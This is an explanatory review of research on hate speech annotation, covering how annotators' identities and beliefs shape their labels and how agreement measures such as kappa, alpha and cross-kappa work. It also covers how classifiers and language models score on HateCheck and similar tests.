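Zeerak Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016) compared crowdworkers with feminist and anti-racism activists, who know the subject well. The crowdworkers were more likely to label a post as hate speech, according to the summary in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022). Perhaps the activists distinguished more strictly between hate speech and language that is only crude.

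More recent evidence is mixed. In *Improving Hate Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, Umansky, Kubli and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on German comments labelled by different groups of people, then tested each copy on the same 494 comments. After training on 250 comments labelled by a non-governmental organisation, the model flagged 151 of the test comments as hateful or toxic. The copies trained on labels from two crowdwork platforms flagged 211 and 213, which fits Waseem's result if the organisation's annotators knew the subject better. But the copy trained on research assistants' labels flagged 239, and the one trained on volunteers' labels flagged 250. These counts suggest that the choice of annotators matters a good deal and that expertise does not always shift labels in the same direction, though they measure the annotators' habits only indirectly, through one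 trained model per group.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021), a study of tweets with and without images, the annotators had labelled online hate before and received at least four weeks of training, but their kappa was 0.40. The annotators with detailed guidelines in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues reached 0.78, though on different posts.

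### Annotators' identities and beliefs

The most detailed study of annotators' beliefs is *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). In it, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, then answered questionnaires that measured their attitudes. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swear words or slurs, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words without attacking any group. The table gives correlations between annotators' attitudes and their average ratings.

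| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | Not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
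| Traditional values | −0.24 | Not significant | 0.25 |

Annotators' scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation between them in how racist they found the anti-Black posts. People who share a post's opinion are unlikely to call it racist. The questionnaire measured resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts expressed a similar view, complaining that there is no white history month.

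Annotators' race mattered much less than their beliefs. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 compared with 3.59 out of 5), but not significantly more racist. The two groups did not differ in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, although the researchers had expected white annotators to rate these as more offensive.

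The first study used only five posts of each kind, so its results could depend on the particular posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, and conservatives gave posts in African American English higher ratings for both racism and offensiveness. Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with Perspective API's scores. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), but it illustrates how a system can look better or worse depending on whose ratings a researcher uses.

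It is harder to find out whether people are more sensitive to hate against their own group. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus records the race of both annotators and targets, but *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) puts the average at only about 3.5 annotators per post, too few to compare groups one post at a time. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore used a Rasch model, which estimates several influences on a rating at once:

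log [P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)] = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the annotator − difficulty of answer k

The left side of the equation is the log odds that an annotator picks one answer over the next milder one. A question about genocide is "difficult" because few comments go that far. Severity is how much it takes for an annotator to call something hateful, so an annotator with *low* severity flags more comments.

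They estimated each annotator's severity twice, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people. For the typical Black annotator, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer for equally hateful comments were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the typical white annotator, the ratio was 0.97, almost no difference. In a separate analysis of all racial groups, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were each significantly more sensitive to comments about their own group, while Latinx annotators were not. These are averages, and most individual annotators showed no statistically reliable difference between target groups.

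A yes-or-no label can hide such differences. One comment in the corpus argued that women don't need to be funny because they can have sex without being funny. Women rated the comment as more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, yet both groups generally agreed that it was not hate speech.

Annotators' stereotypes and personal traits also have some influence on how they judge hate speech. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), novice annotators who thought of a group as competent labelled more of the posts mentioning it as hate speech, and disagreed less with other annotators about those posts. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) links age and personality to how people answer questions about hateful content.

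*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, 2026) analysed 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour from the same corpus and found that the kinds of words that predict a high rating depend on the annotator's race. This explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for what all annotators had in common, so it doesn't show that people of different races judge hate speech by entirely different standards. White annotators seemed to respond more to open hostility, such as talk of attacks and killing, and annotators of colour more to material that depends on context. This contrast would matter for implicit hate if it held up, but the word clusters behind it changed when the analysis used a different set of word representations.

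A person's background may also affect their ratings only when they are thinking about it. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people to rate posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale of harm. Before rating, 60 of them discussed a related situation with a chatbot, which asked about their own experience and turned their answers into a short first-person account. The other 44 rated the posts without this discussion. The first group judged the posts more harmful on average (3.12 compared with 2.78) but agreed less with one another (an alpha of 0.066 compared with 0.111).

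In a sample of 240 written explanations, annotators who had talked to the chatbot cited personal experience, group membership or familiar rhetoric in 50.8% of cases, compared with 20.8% for those who had not. They were no more hesitant, so the two groups seem to have reached equally firm conclusions from different starting points, which is hard to explain by carelessness. The effects are probably larger than they would be on ordinary posts, because the researchers wrote the 30 posts so that people with relevant experience would read them differently from everyone else.

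### Do people disagree more about implicit hate?

Annotators may disagree more about implicit hate speech than about explicit hate speech, since the reader of an implicit post has to supply part of its meaning, but the evidence for this is weak. Agreement was close to chance on the posts in *Activating the Annotator*, which contain no slurs or open threats. Those posts were chosen to divide people, though, so they don't show how divisive implicit hate usually is. Comparing whole datasets is not much better. Annotators agreed far more on HateCheck's mostly explicit sentences than on *ToxiGen*'s mostly implicit ones, but HateCheck's builders had left out some of the material most likely to divide people.

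In the most direct comparison, *Deciphering Implicit Hate*, trained annotators agreed more often on implicit hate than on explicit hate, which surprised the researchers. They suggest two reasons. They had expected trouble with implicit hate, so their guidelines explained it at greater length. Explicit slurs can also be hard to judge when annotators know nothing about the author, who may be using a reclaimed word. *Annotators with Attitudes* offers some support for the second reason, since its conservative annotators gave distinctly higher racism ratings to posts in African American English that contained a reclaimed slur.

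One study is weak evidence, and few others report agreement by class. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief et al.) reports only overall agreement for its three-way labels. The kappa for ISHate measures how well annotators could tell explicit from implicit hate, not whether they agreed that an implicit post was hateful. The Gab Hate Corpus probably has the data to test this properly.

If one annotator answers "explicit hate" and another "implicit hate", they disagree about the class but agree that the post is hateful. Counting this as ordinary disagreement would make both classes look more contentious than they are. Sorting posts by majority vote and then measuring agreement within each class is also circular, because the same votes determine both the class and the level of agreement. It would be better to have one set of annotators judge how openly a post expresses its meaning and another judge whether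 it is hateful.

People probably disagree more about irony and insinuation than about open threats. It is much less certain that they disagree more about the "implicit" class of a typical dataset, which includes plain statements of prejudice, than about an "explicit" class full of slurs. Disagreement probably depends more on how much the reader has to guess about a post's author than on whether the post contains a slur.

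### One standard or a range of views

Röttger and colleagues describe two ways to deal with disagreement between annotators. In *prescriptive* annotation, dataset builders write detailed guidelines and train annotators to apply them regardless of their own views. In *descriptive* annotation, dataset builders ask annotators for their own views and keep all the answers.

Prescriptive annotation suits a company that needs to enforce a policy. Disagreement then means that either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the builders can fix both problems. Outsiders can also read the written standard and object to it. But good guidelines take a lot of work (those for Facebook's moderators, leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages), and they never cover every case. Whoever chooses the standard may also ignore the people whom hate speech targets. High agreement shows only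 that annotators applied the standard consistently, which they can do even if it is biased.

Descriptive annotation shows which posts people disagree about and who takes which side, and it keeps a minority's view in the data. It has the same difficulties as an opinion survey. A dataset's builders must decide whose opinions they want, and may need dozens or even hundreds of people per post to represent them. This is expensive, and *Annotators with Attitudes* could use 641 annotators partly because they rated only 15 posts. Mistakes are also harder to find, since an odd answer may be sincere.

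The choice between prescriptive and descriptive data determines what a researcher can compare a model with. With prescriptive data, the natural comparison is the label that the guidelines support, ideally after an expert has settled disputed cases. The model should receive the same guidelines in its prompt, so that its errors are failures to apply them. Descriptive data has no single correct label. If 12 of 20 people call a post hateful, a model that answers "yes" agrees with 60% of them, and a model that answers "no" is not simply wrong. A researcher can compare the model's answers with the whole distribution of votes or with those of a particular group, such as the people a post targets.

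Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets commit neither to collecting annotators' own opinions (descriptive annotation) nor to having them apply the researchers' definition (prescriptive annotation). *Latent Hatred* seems to be an example. Its workers read definitions and passed a test, as in prescriptive annotation, but the three who labeled each tweet all agreed less than half the time. Its majority labels therefore reflect partly the researchers' definition and partly the opinions of those three workers. When a model disagrees with one of these labels, it may have misapplied the definition or only differed from two of the workers.

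## How is a model's agreement with people measured?

A model's labels can score well on one measure of agreement with people and poorly on another. Some measures compare the model with a gold label, and others compare it with individual annotators. Comparing it with individual annotators is often more informative, because a gold label can hide a split vote. The common measures are easiest to compare on one invented set of labels.

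### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose that people label 200 of 1,000 posts hateful. A model flags 260 posts, of which 150 are among the 200.

| | People: hateful | People: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: hateful** | 150 | 110 | 260 |
| **Model: not hateful** | 50 | 690 | 740 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model and the people give the same label to 840 of the 1,000 posts, so their raw agreement is 0.84. Precision is 0.58 (150/260), recall is 0.75 (150/200), and F1 is 0.65.

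Raw agreement is high here mainly because most posts are harmless. A model that flagged nothing would still reach 0.80 agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often two raters would agree if each flagged posts at their usual rate but chose them at random. The people flag 20% of posts and the model 26%, so by chance both would flag 0.20 × 0.26 = 0.052 of the posts and both would leave 0.80 × 0.74 = 0.592 unflagged. Expected agreement is the sum of these, 0.644.

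kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) = 0.55

The model therefore achieves 55% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. The model that flagged nothing would have a kappa of 0.

Researchers often interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Journals typically expect at least 0.6. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, object that such thresholds date from a time when two graduate students labelled a balanced set of items under detailed guidelines. They consider the thresholds unreasonable for crowdworkers judging subjective questions and cite values between 0.2 and 0.4 for the toxicity of online discussions.

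Kappa also depends on how common hate is in the sample. Suppose the same model still catches 75% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 13.75% of harmless ones, but only 40 of the 1,000 posts are hateful. Raw agreement rises slightly, to 0.86, while kappa falls to 0.25. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. A kappa from the Gab Hate Corpus therefore isn't directly comparable with one from *Latent Hatred*, where hate is much more common.

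### Explicit and implicit posts

Now suppose that 60 of the 200 hateful posts are explicit and 140 implicit. The model catches 57 of the explicit posts (95%) and 93 of the implicit ones (66%). The overall recall of 0.75 does not show this gap, and it also depends on the mix of explicit and implicit posts. If 140 posts were explicit and 60 implicit, and the model caught the same share of each type, its recall would be about 0.87 and its kappa 0.63, which would raise its agreement from "moderate" to "substantial".

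Calculating kappa or F1 separately for explicit and implicit hate doesn't necessarily fix this, because the harmless posts belong to neither class. If all 800 of them go into both calculations, kappa is 0.45 for explicit hate and 0.44 for implicit hate, and F1 is slightly higher for implicit hate (0.54 compared with 0.50). The same 110 false alarms count against the model in both calculations, but they lower the F1 for explicit hate more because there are only 60 explicit posts, compared with 140 implicit ones.

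Kappa is also uninformative when the sample leaves out harmless posts. If people call every post hateful, the agreement expected by chance always equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero even for a model that catches 95% of the posts. It is clearer to report recall for each class and the share of harmless posts that the model flags (here about 14%).

### More than two annotators

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several, and Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing labels and ordered scales, on which a small difference between two ratings counts for less than a large one. Alpha is usually written in terms of disagreement:

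alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

These measures also differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own rate of flagging, whereas Fleiss' kappa and alpha pool the rates, on the assumption that raters are interchangeable. This hardly matters in the invented example, where the rates are 20% and 26%, but it matters a great deal when the rates are far apart. Suppose one model flags 10 of 100 posts, and another flags the same 10 and 50 more. They agree on half the posts. Cohen's kappa is 0.14, slightly better than chance, but Fleiss' kappa is about −0.10, because it counts the difference in rates as additional disagreement.

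Pooling makes sense for crowdworkers who each label a few posts. But a particular model is not interchangeable with a person, so a researcher will usually want to know separately whether the model flags too many posts.

### The human baseline

A kappa of 0.55 or an F1 of 0.65 may be excellent or poor, depending on how well people agree with one another on the same posts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual annotators also disagree with the majority label, so even a person would not score perfectly against it.

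Scoring each annotator against the gold label inflates their scores, because their own labels helped to decide it. If three people labelled posts by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, because an annotator is outvoted only when both of the others disagree with them. The usual remedy is to leave out one annotator at a time and compare that person with the rest. The model should be compared with the same remaining annotators. Comparing the model with the majority of all three, but each person with only the other two, would hold them to different standards.

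### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, between 50 and 100 posts. The steps are:

1. Remove one annotator. For each post, find the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the removed annotator.
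2. Count the posts on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and the posts on which the person's share is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a tolerance from the person's proportion of posts, since human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's proportion is significantly higher than the person's reduced one. If it is, the model beats that annotator.
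5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The share of annotators that the model beats is its winning rate, and it passes at 0.5 or more.

For example, suppose three crowdworkers label 100 posts. When one of them is removed, the model and that worker tie on 86 posts, the model does better on 6 and the worker does better on 8. The model's proportion is therefore 0.92 and the worker's is 0.94. The 0.02 difference is well within the tolerance of 0.1, and the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the results for the other two workers were the same, the model would have a winning rate of 1, although each worker did slightly better than the model. A pass means that the model is good enough for its price, which is a weaker claim than that it labels as well as a person.

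Whether a model passes therefore depends a good deal on the tolerance. Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets, none of them about hate speech. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. But when they varied the tolerance for four of the models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05. The suggested values are also most lenient when the annotators are experts, because experts are expensive. A researcher who cares more about accuracy than cost might reasonably want the opposite.

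Rare classes are a more serious problem for hate speech. Calderon and colleagues show that a model could pass by always giving the most common label. On a random sample with 5% hateful posts, a model that never flagged anything would tie with a person on about 95% of posts and lose on the other 5%, assuming the annotators agreed with one another. That gap is within the tolerance for crowdworkers, and with 100 posts the model would pass. They propose weighting each post by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so that hateful and harmless posts carry equal total weight.

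The test also favours the majority view. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always predicts the majority label gets the best possible score. But they note that in hate speech, often only one sensitive annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, spots the offensive content. They suggest giving more weight to posts that one annotator flags, or to annotators from minority groups.

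### A test for datasets with many annotators

The alternative annotator test assumes that the same people labelled all the posts. In large hate speech datasets, such as the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, each person usually labelled only some of them.

AltRA-Test avoids this requirement. For each post, it draws three human labels at random and replaces one with the model's. Omar and colleagues compare Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels with alpha for the mixed ones, and repeat this on 300 random resamples of the posts. By default, the model passes if replacing the label increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. Because alpha corrects for chance, a model that never flags anything would be much less likely to pass. In simulations, about 100 items were often enough, though tasks with only two labels needed more.

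Omar and colleagues tested 11 models on 300 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, using a three-step scale instead of yes or no. Alpha among the human annotators was 0.53, so the alpha of the mixed labels had to be reliably above about 0.48 for a model to pass. No model passed with the default prompt. Mixed labels that included Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average alpha of 0.50, which was above the limit but too uncertain for a pass. Two of the three pairs in each mixed set include the model, so a mixed alpha of 0.50 corresponds to an alpha of about 0.49 between Gemini and a person, if they use the labels at similar rates. This is only slightly lower than the 0.53 among the human annotators.

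Whether a model passes still depends on which people the test includes. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew labels from all the annotators, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators. Very low human agreement is also a problem, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. In simulations, a model that guessed at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

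### Cross-replication reliability

Some researchers argue that ordinary kappa is unfair to models on subjective tasks, because people also disagree on them. One proposed alternative is cross-kappa, which Wong and colleagues introduced to compare groups of human annotators. It works like Cohen's kappa but takes one label in every pair from each group. Crowdworkers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur had labelled the emotions on faces in the same videos, and the researchers used cross-kappa to measure agreement between each pair of cities.

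Cross-kappa, which measures agreement between groups, can reveal differences that agreement within each group doesn't show. When workers labelled faces for contentment, kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but cross-kappa between the two cities was −0.03. Workers in each city were fairly consistent with one another, but the two groups labelled different faces as content.

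A low cross-kappa is harder to interpret when the workers within each city also disagree. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the square root of the product of the two groups' internal reliabilities:

normalised kappa = cross-kappa / √(reliability of group A × reliability of group B)

For awe, kappa was only 0.12 in both Mexico City and Budapest, cross-kappa was 0.08, and the normalised value was 0.69. The formula adapts a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 for correlations between noisy measurements. If individual workers make random errors, these cancel out in the average of many workers, and the normalised value estimates how closely the two cities' averages would correspond. It therefore measures similarity between groups and can be high even when any two workers seldom agree.

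### Three small models and three datasets

Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to language models in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, treating three models as one group of annotators and three people per post as the other. They called the measure "cross-rater reliability" in their preprint but went back to its original name in the version published in May 2026.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. All three are small, and the researchers compressed their weights to four bits to save computing power. They are far less capable than the best current models, so their results are weak evidence of what those models can do. The prompt did not define hate speech, and the models could answer only "True" or "False". This probably hurt the DeepSeek-trained model in particular, since it was built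 to reason before answering.

Piot and colleagues used the Spanish dataset DETESTS, *HateXplain*, and the posts in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus that had exactly three annotators. In *HateXplain*, they counted offensive posts as not hateful. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their published figures.

| | DETESTS | *HateXplain* | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 9,906 | 20,109 | 9,133 |
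| Kappa between two people (mean) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Kappa between one person and the other two (mean) | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Nemo against the human majority | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Llama against the human majority | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek against the human majority | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Kappa between two models (mean) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Normalised kappa, people and models | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
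| Cross-kappa before normalising | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Cross-kappa divided by human reliability only | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Even Nemo scored well below a human annotator on ordinary kappa. Its kappa on *HateXplain* fell from 0.34 to about 0.24 when Piot and colleagues compared it with two people at a time, which is the fairer comparison. The human figure was 0.47, roughly twice as high.

They conclude that normalised kappa shows "a more positive picture", with the models partly capturing human patterns. But much of the improvement comes from the models' disagreement with one another, which raises the normalised value. On DETESTS, the human reliability is 0.784 and the models' is 0.195. Normalised kappa is the cross-kappa divided by the square root of their product, which is 0.391, so a normalised value of 0.357 implies a cross-kappa of only 0.14. If the models had agreed with one another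 as well as the people did, while matching the people no better, the normalised value would have been 0.18.

That would be reasonable if the models' disagreements were random noise around a shared judgement, but they don't appear to be. On *HateXplain*, Nemo wrongly flagged 7,175 posts, about ten times as many as Llama. Averaging more such models would not necessarily bring their labels closer to people's. A researcher who uses one model will also get that model's labels, including its errors, rather than an average over many models. For comparisons between crowdworkers and experts, Wong and colleagues suggest dividing by the experts' reliability alone. The last row of the table applies this to the models, and the results are much less favourable to them.

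The normalised value also depends on how the models' internal agreement is calculated. Piot and colleagues used the mean of the pairwise Cohen's kappas. Fleiss' kappa for the same models was 0.045 on DETESTS and slightly negative on the other two datasets, presumably because the models flag posts at very different rates. With Fleiss' kappa in the formula, the DETESTS result would rise to 0.74, and the other two could not be calculated because they would require the square root of a negative number. The normalised value is therefore not much use when the members of one group barely agree with each other.

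The published results also contain an inconsistency. Piot and colleagues report that Llama missed 2,794 hateful posts on *HateXplain* and wrongly flagged 691. If these counts cover all 20,109 posts, about 5,930 of which are hateful, Llama's kappa would be about 0.54, not the reported 0.03. DeepSeek's counts imply a similar figure, while Nemo's imply 0.29, close to the reported 0.34. The counts may cover only some of the posts. Still, the near-zero kappas for Llama and DeepSeek warrant some caution, especially as Omar and colleagues got better results from Llama 3.1 8B on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Their mixed alphas imply that the model's agreement with people was between about 0.15 and 0.35, depending on the prompt, though Omar and colleagues gave the model the annotation guidelines and a three-step scale.

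### Ranking classifiers with a model's labels

A model that labels individual posts badly might still be useful for ranking hate speech classifiers. To test this, Piot and colleagues simulated classifiers by flipping a random percentage of the human majority labels. They ranked the simulated classifiers by F1 twice, once against the human labels and once against a model's labels, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

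| Labels used for ranking | DETESTS | *HateXplain* | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemo | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Llama | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek | 0.89 | 0.42 | −0.75 |

Nemo's labels produced almost exactly the same ranking of classifiers as human labels, and the average F1 scores were within 0.08 of those from human labels. With Llama's and DeepSeek's labels, the scores differed from the human-label scores by 0.34 to 0.37, even where the rankings were good. Piot and colleagues conclude that carefully selected models can help compare classifiers when human labels are scarce, if researchers check the correlation on their own dataset.

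However, the high correlations follow largely from the way the classifiers were simulated. Suppose that a model agrees with people on a share *a* of the posts, and that a simulated classifier flips a random share *p* of the human labels. The classifier's expected agreement with the model is then:

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = a − p(2a − 1)

Whenever *a* is above 0.5, agreement with the model falls steadily as *p* rises. In the invented example, where *a* is 0.84, flipping another 10% of the labels lowers this agreement by 6.8 percentage points. With enough posts, any labels that match people's more than half the time will rank such classifiers correctly by accuracy. Ranking by F1 is slightly different because F1 also depends on how many posts a classifier flags, but labels with a modest positive relationship to the human labels are usually good enough to get the order right.

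The inverted ranking has a similar explanation. Only about a quarter of the posts in the Measuring Hate Speech sample are hateful, so randomly flipping labels adds more flags than it removes, and the worst simulated classifiers flag the most posts. Flagging more posts raises F1 when the reference labels are unrelated to the human ones. DeepSeek's labels are close to that case, with a kappa of −0.02 on this dataset, so we would expect an inverted ranking.

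Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of post rather than make random errors, and a language model may miss the same kinds. In the invented example, a classifier that copied the model exactly, including its failure to catch a third of the implicit hate, would have an F1 of 1 against the model's labels. Scoring against those labels would therefore rank it above a perfect classifier, one that copied the people exactly, which would have an F1 of 0.65. To find out how often something like this happens in practice, researchers would have to rank real, separately trained classifiers against both sets of labels.

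## How well do models recognise explicit hate?

A model can catch nearly every slur and still be poor at recognising explicit hate, because people also use slurs to describe themselves, quote them to object to them, and repeat hateful claims to argue against them. A model that reacts only to the words will flag these harmless posts along with the attacks. HateCheck includes harmless sentences to test whether a model can distinguish such posts from attacks.

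### HateCheck's contrasts

Röttger and colleagues wrote each harmless sentence in HateCheck as a direct contrast to a hateful one. They tested four systems, all older than today's language models. Two were BERT models, trained on tweet datasets from Davidson and colleagues and from Founta and colleagues respectively. The third was Perspective API, with its score for attacks on identity, and the fourth was SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. They tested the two commercial systems in December 2020 and January 2021. The table gives the percentage of hateful sentences, then of harmless ones, that each system classified correctly.

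| Hateful / harmless | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing at a group / swearing at nobody | 83 / 99 | 73 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 1 / 100 |
| Slur as an attack / reclaimed slur | 60 / 40 | 41 / 33 | 66 / 28 | 50 / 19 |
| Dehumanising claim / quotation that condemns one | 91 / 27 | 81 / 33 | 99 / 16 | 10 / 80 |
| "[Group] lives do not matter" / "No [group] deserves to die" | 85 / 13 | 61 / 12 | 96 / 4 | 3 / 96 |

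A system that gave every sentence the same answer would average 50% on each row. Perspective and the two BERT models did far better on swearing, so they could tell different uses of a swear word apart. On slurs, no system averaged more than 50%. On negation, Perspective caught nearly all the hateful sentences but also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. SiftNinja did well on the harmless sentences in most rows only because it seldom flagged anything, and it missed 91% of all the hateful sentences.

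Overall accuracy was 77% for Perspective and between 33% and 63% for the other three systems. Since 69% of the sentences are hateful, a program that flagged every sentence would have been more accurate than those three. The human annotators, by contrast, agreed almost perfectly on these sentences (Fleiss' kappa of 0.93).

The results for individual slurs suggest that the BERT models had learned a separate rule for each word. The model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets correctly classified 90% of the sentences with a reclaimed anti-Black slur but none of those with "queer". The model trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets correctly classified 73% of the sentences with "queer" but none of those with the anti-Black slur. Both models have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from their training data. Each word appears in fewer than 20 sentences, but the gaps are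 too large to be chance.

### Prompted language models

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three fairly small open models on HateCheck, using zero-shot prompts. Without a definition of hate speech in the prompt, Llama 3 8B reached a macro-F1 of 0.85, Mistral 7B 0.79 and Flan-T5-XL 0.72. Perspective's 2020 results work out to about 0.70 on a slightly smaller version of the test, so Llama did clearly better overall.

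The improvement did not extend to counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate. Llama misclassified 94% of one set of these sentences, which includes "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Perspective had misclassified 84% of the sentences that quote hate to denounce it. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama may have seen HateCheck during training, because it scored best when given no definition. Even if it did, its errors on counter-speech suggest that it had not memorised the labels.

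Researchers have also run these tests in other languages. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) was an early test of a prompted model, using the 36,582 sentences of *Multilingual HateCheck*. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues adapted the sentences to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese in *SEAHateCheck* (2026). They tested 12 models on these and on an earlier set in four languages of Singapore. OpenAI's o3 was the best in every language, with F1 scores from 0.80 in Thai to 0.89 in Indonesian. Google's Gemini scored between 0.75 and 0.85, and DeepSeek between 0.66 and 0.77. Gemma, a smaller open model, beat DeepSeek in seven of the eight languages.

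Most models scored near the top on direct threats, slurs and hateful swearing. Their lowest scores were on the two counter-speech tests, and they also did badly on negated hate. Röttger and colleagues had found the same weaknesses five years earlier. Training the open models on labelled social media posts helped with counter-speech in several languages, but many still did worse than chance on it. In some languages the training also made them worse at recognising implicit hate. Ng and colleagues think the training posts contained plenty of open hate but few examples of people arguing against it.

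Three native speakers checked each sentence in a large sample of these, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85. The researchers then kept only the sentences that all three labelled as intended. This filtering guarantees a perfect human score on the final set, so the kappa is a better guide to how well people agree.

Ng and colleagues also had a language model write longer, more colloquial sentences, and o3's F1 on these fell to between 0.75 and 0.85. But only 72% of the sampled sentences in the four Southeast Asian languages met the researchers' standards, so faulty test sentences may explain part of the drop.

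None of these models is among the newest, and later ones may handle counter-speech better. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) evaluated GPT-5.1 on representative samples of real posts, but the precision and recall it reports don't distinguish false alarms caused by counter-speech from other false alarms.

### Slurs and target groups in seven systems

If models recognise open attacks so reliably, different models should give similar answers about them. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on the same sentences:

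- the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, which score a text for hate and other harms
- four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3
- Perspective API

Each hateful sentence begins with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds a hateful phrase. Most end with a call to exclude or harm the group. The group's name is either a neutral word or a slur. Combining these parts in every possible way produced 958,500 sentences, a total that fits 54 hateful phrases, although the paper reports 55. Because every group appears with the same phrases, any difference between two groups' average scores must come from the groups' names.

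| Target named in the sentence | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| The most severe anti-Black slur | 0.81 (Perspective) | 1.00 (Claude, Mistral's service) |
| Asians | 0.63 (Perspective) | 1.00 (Mistral's service) |
| Christians | 0.59 (GPT-4o, Perspective) | 0.97 (Mistral's service) |
| "Woke people" | 0.42 (OpenAI's service) | 0.94 (Mistral's service) |

The systems agreed most closely on the most severe slurs. The standard deviation of their seven average scores was between 0.09 and 0.12 for three of these slurs, but above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

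Some of the disagreement about other groups is about the definition of hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately left a definition out of the prompt, and many definitions, including HateCheck's, don't protect people for their political views. A low score for an attack on "woke people" may therefore be correct. Across all the systems, the average score was 0.82 for attacks based on sexual orientation and 0.79 for those based on race, compared with 0.50 for attacks on interest groups such as animal rights activists. The gap for Christians is harder to explain this way, since religion is a protected characteristic under almost any definition.

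The scores also use different scales. The moderation services return a measure of confidence, while the language models were asked for a rating. OpenAI's service flags a text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a text that scored 0.5 on both.

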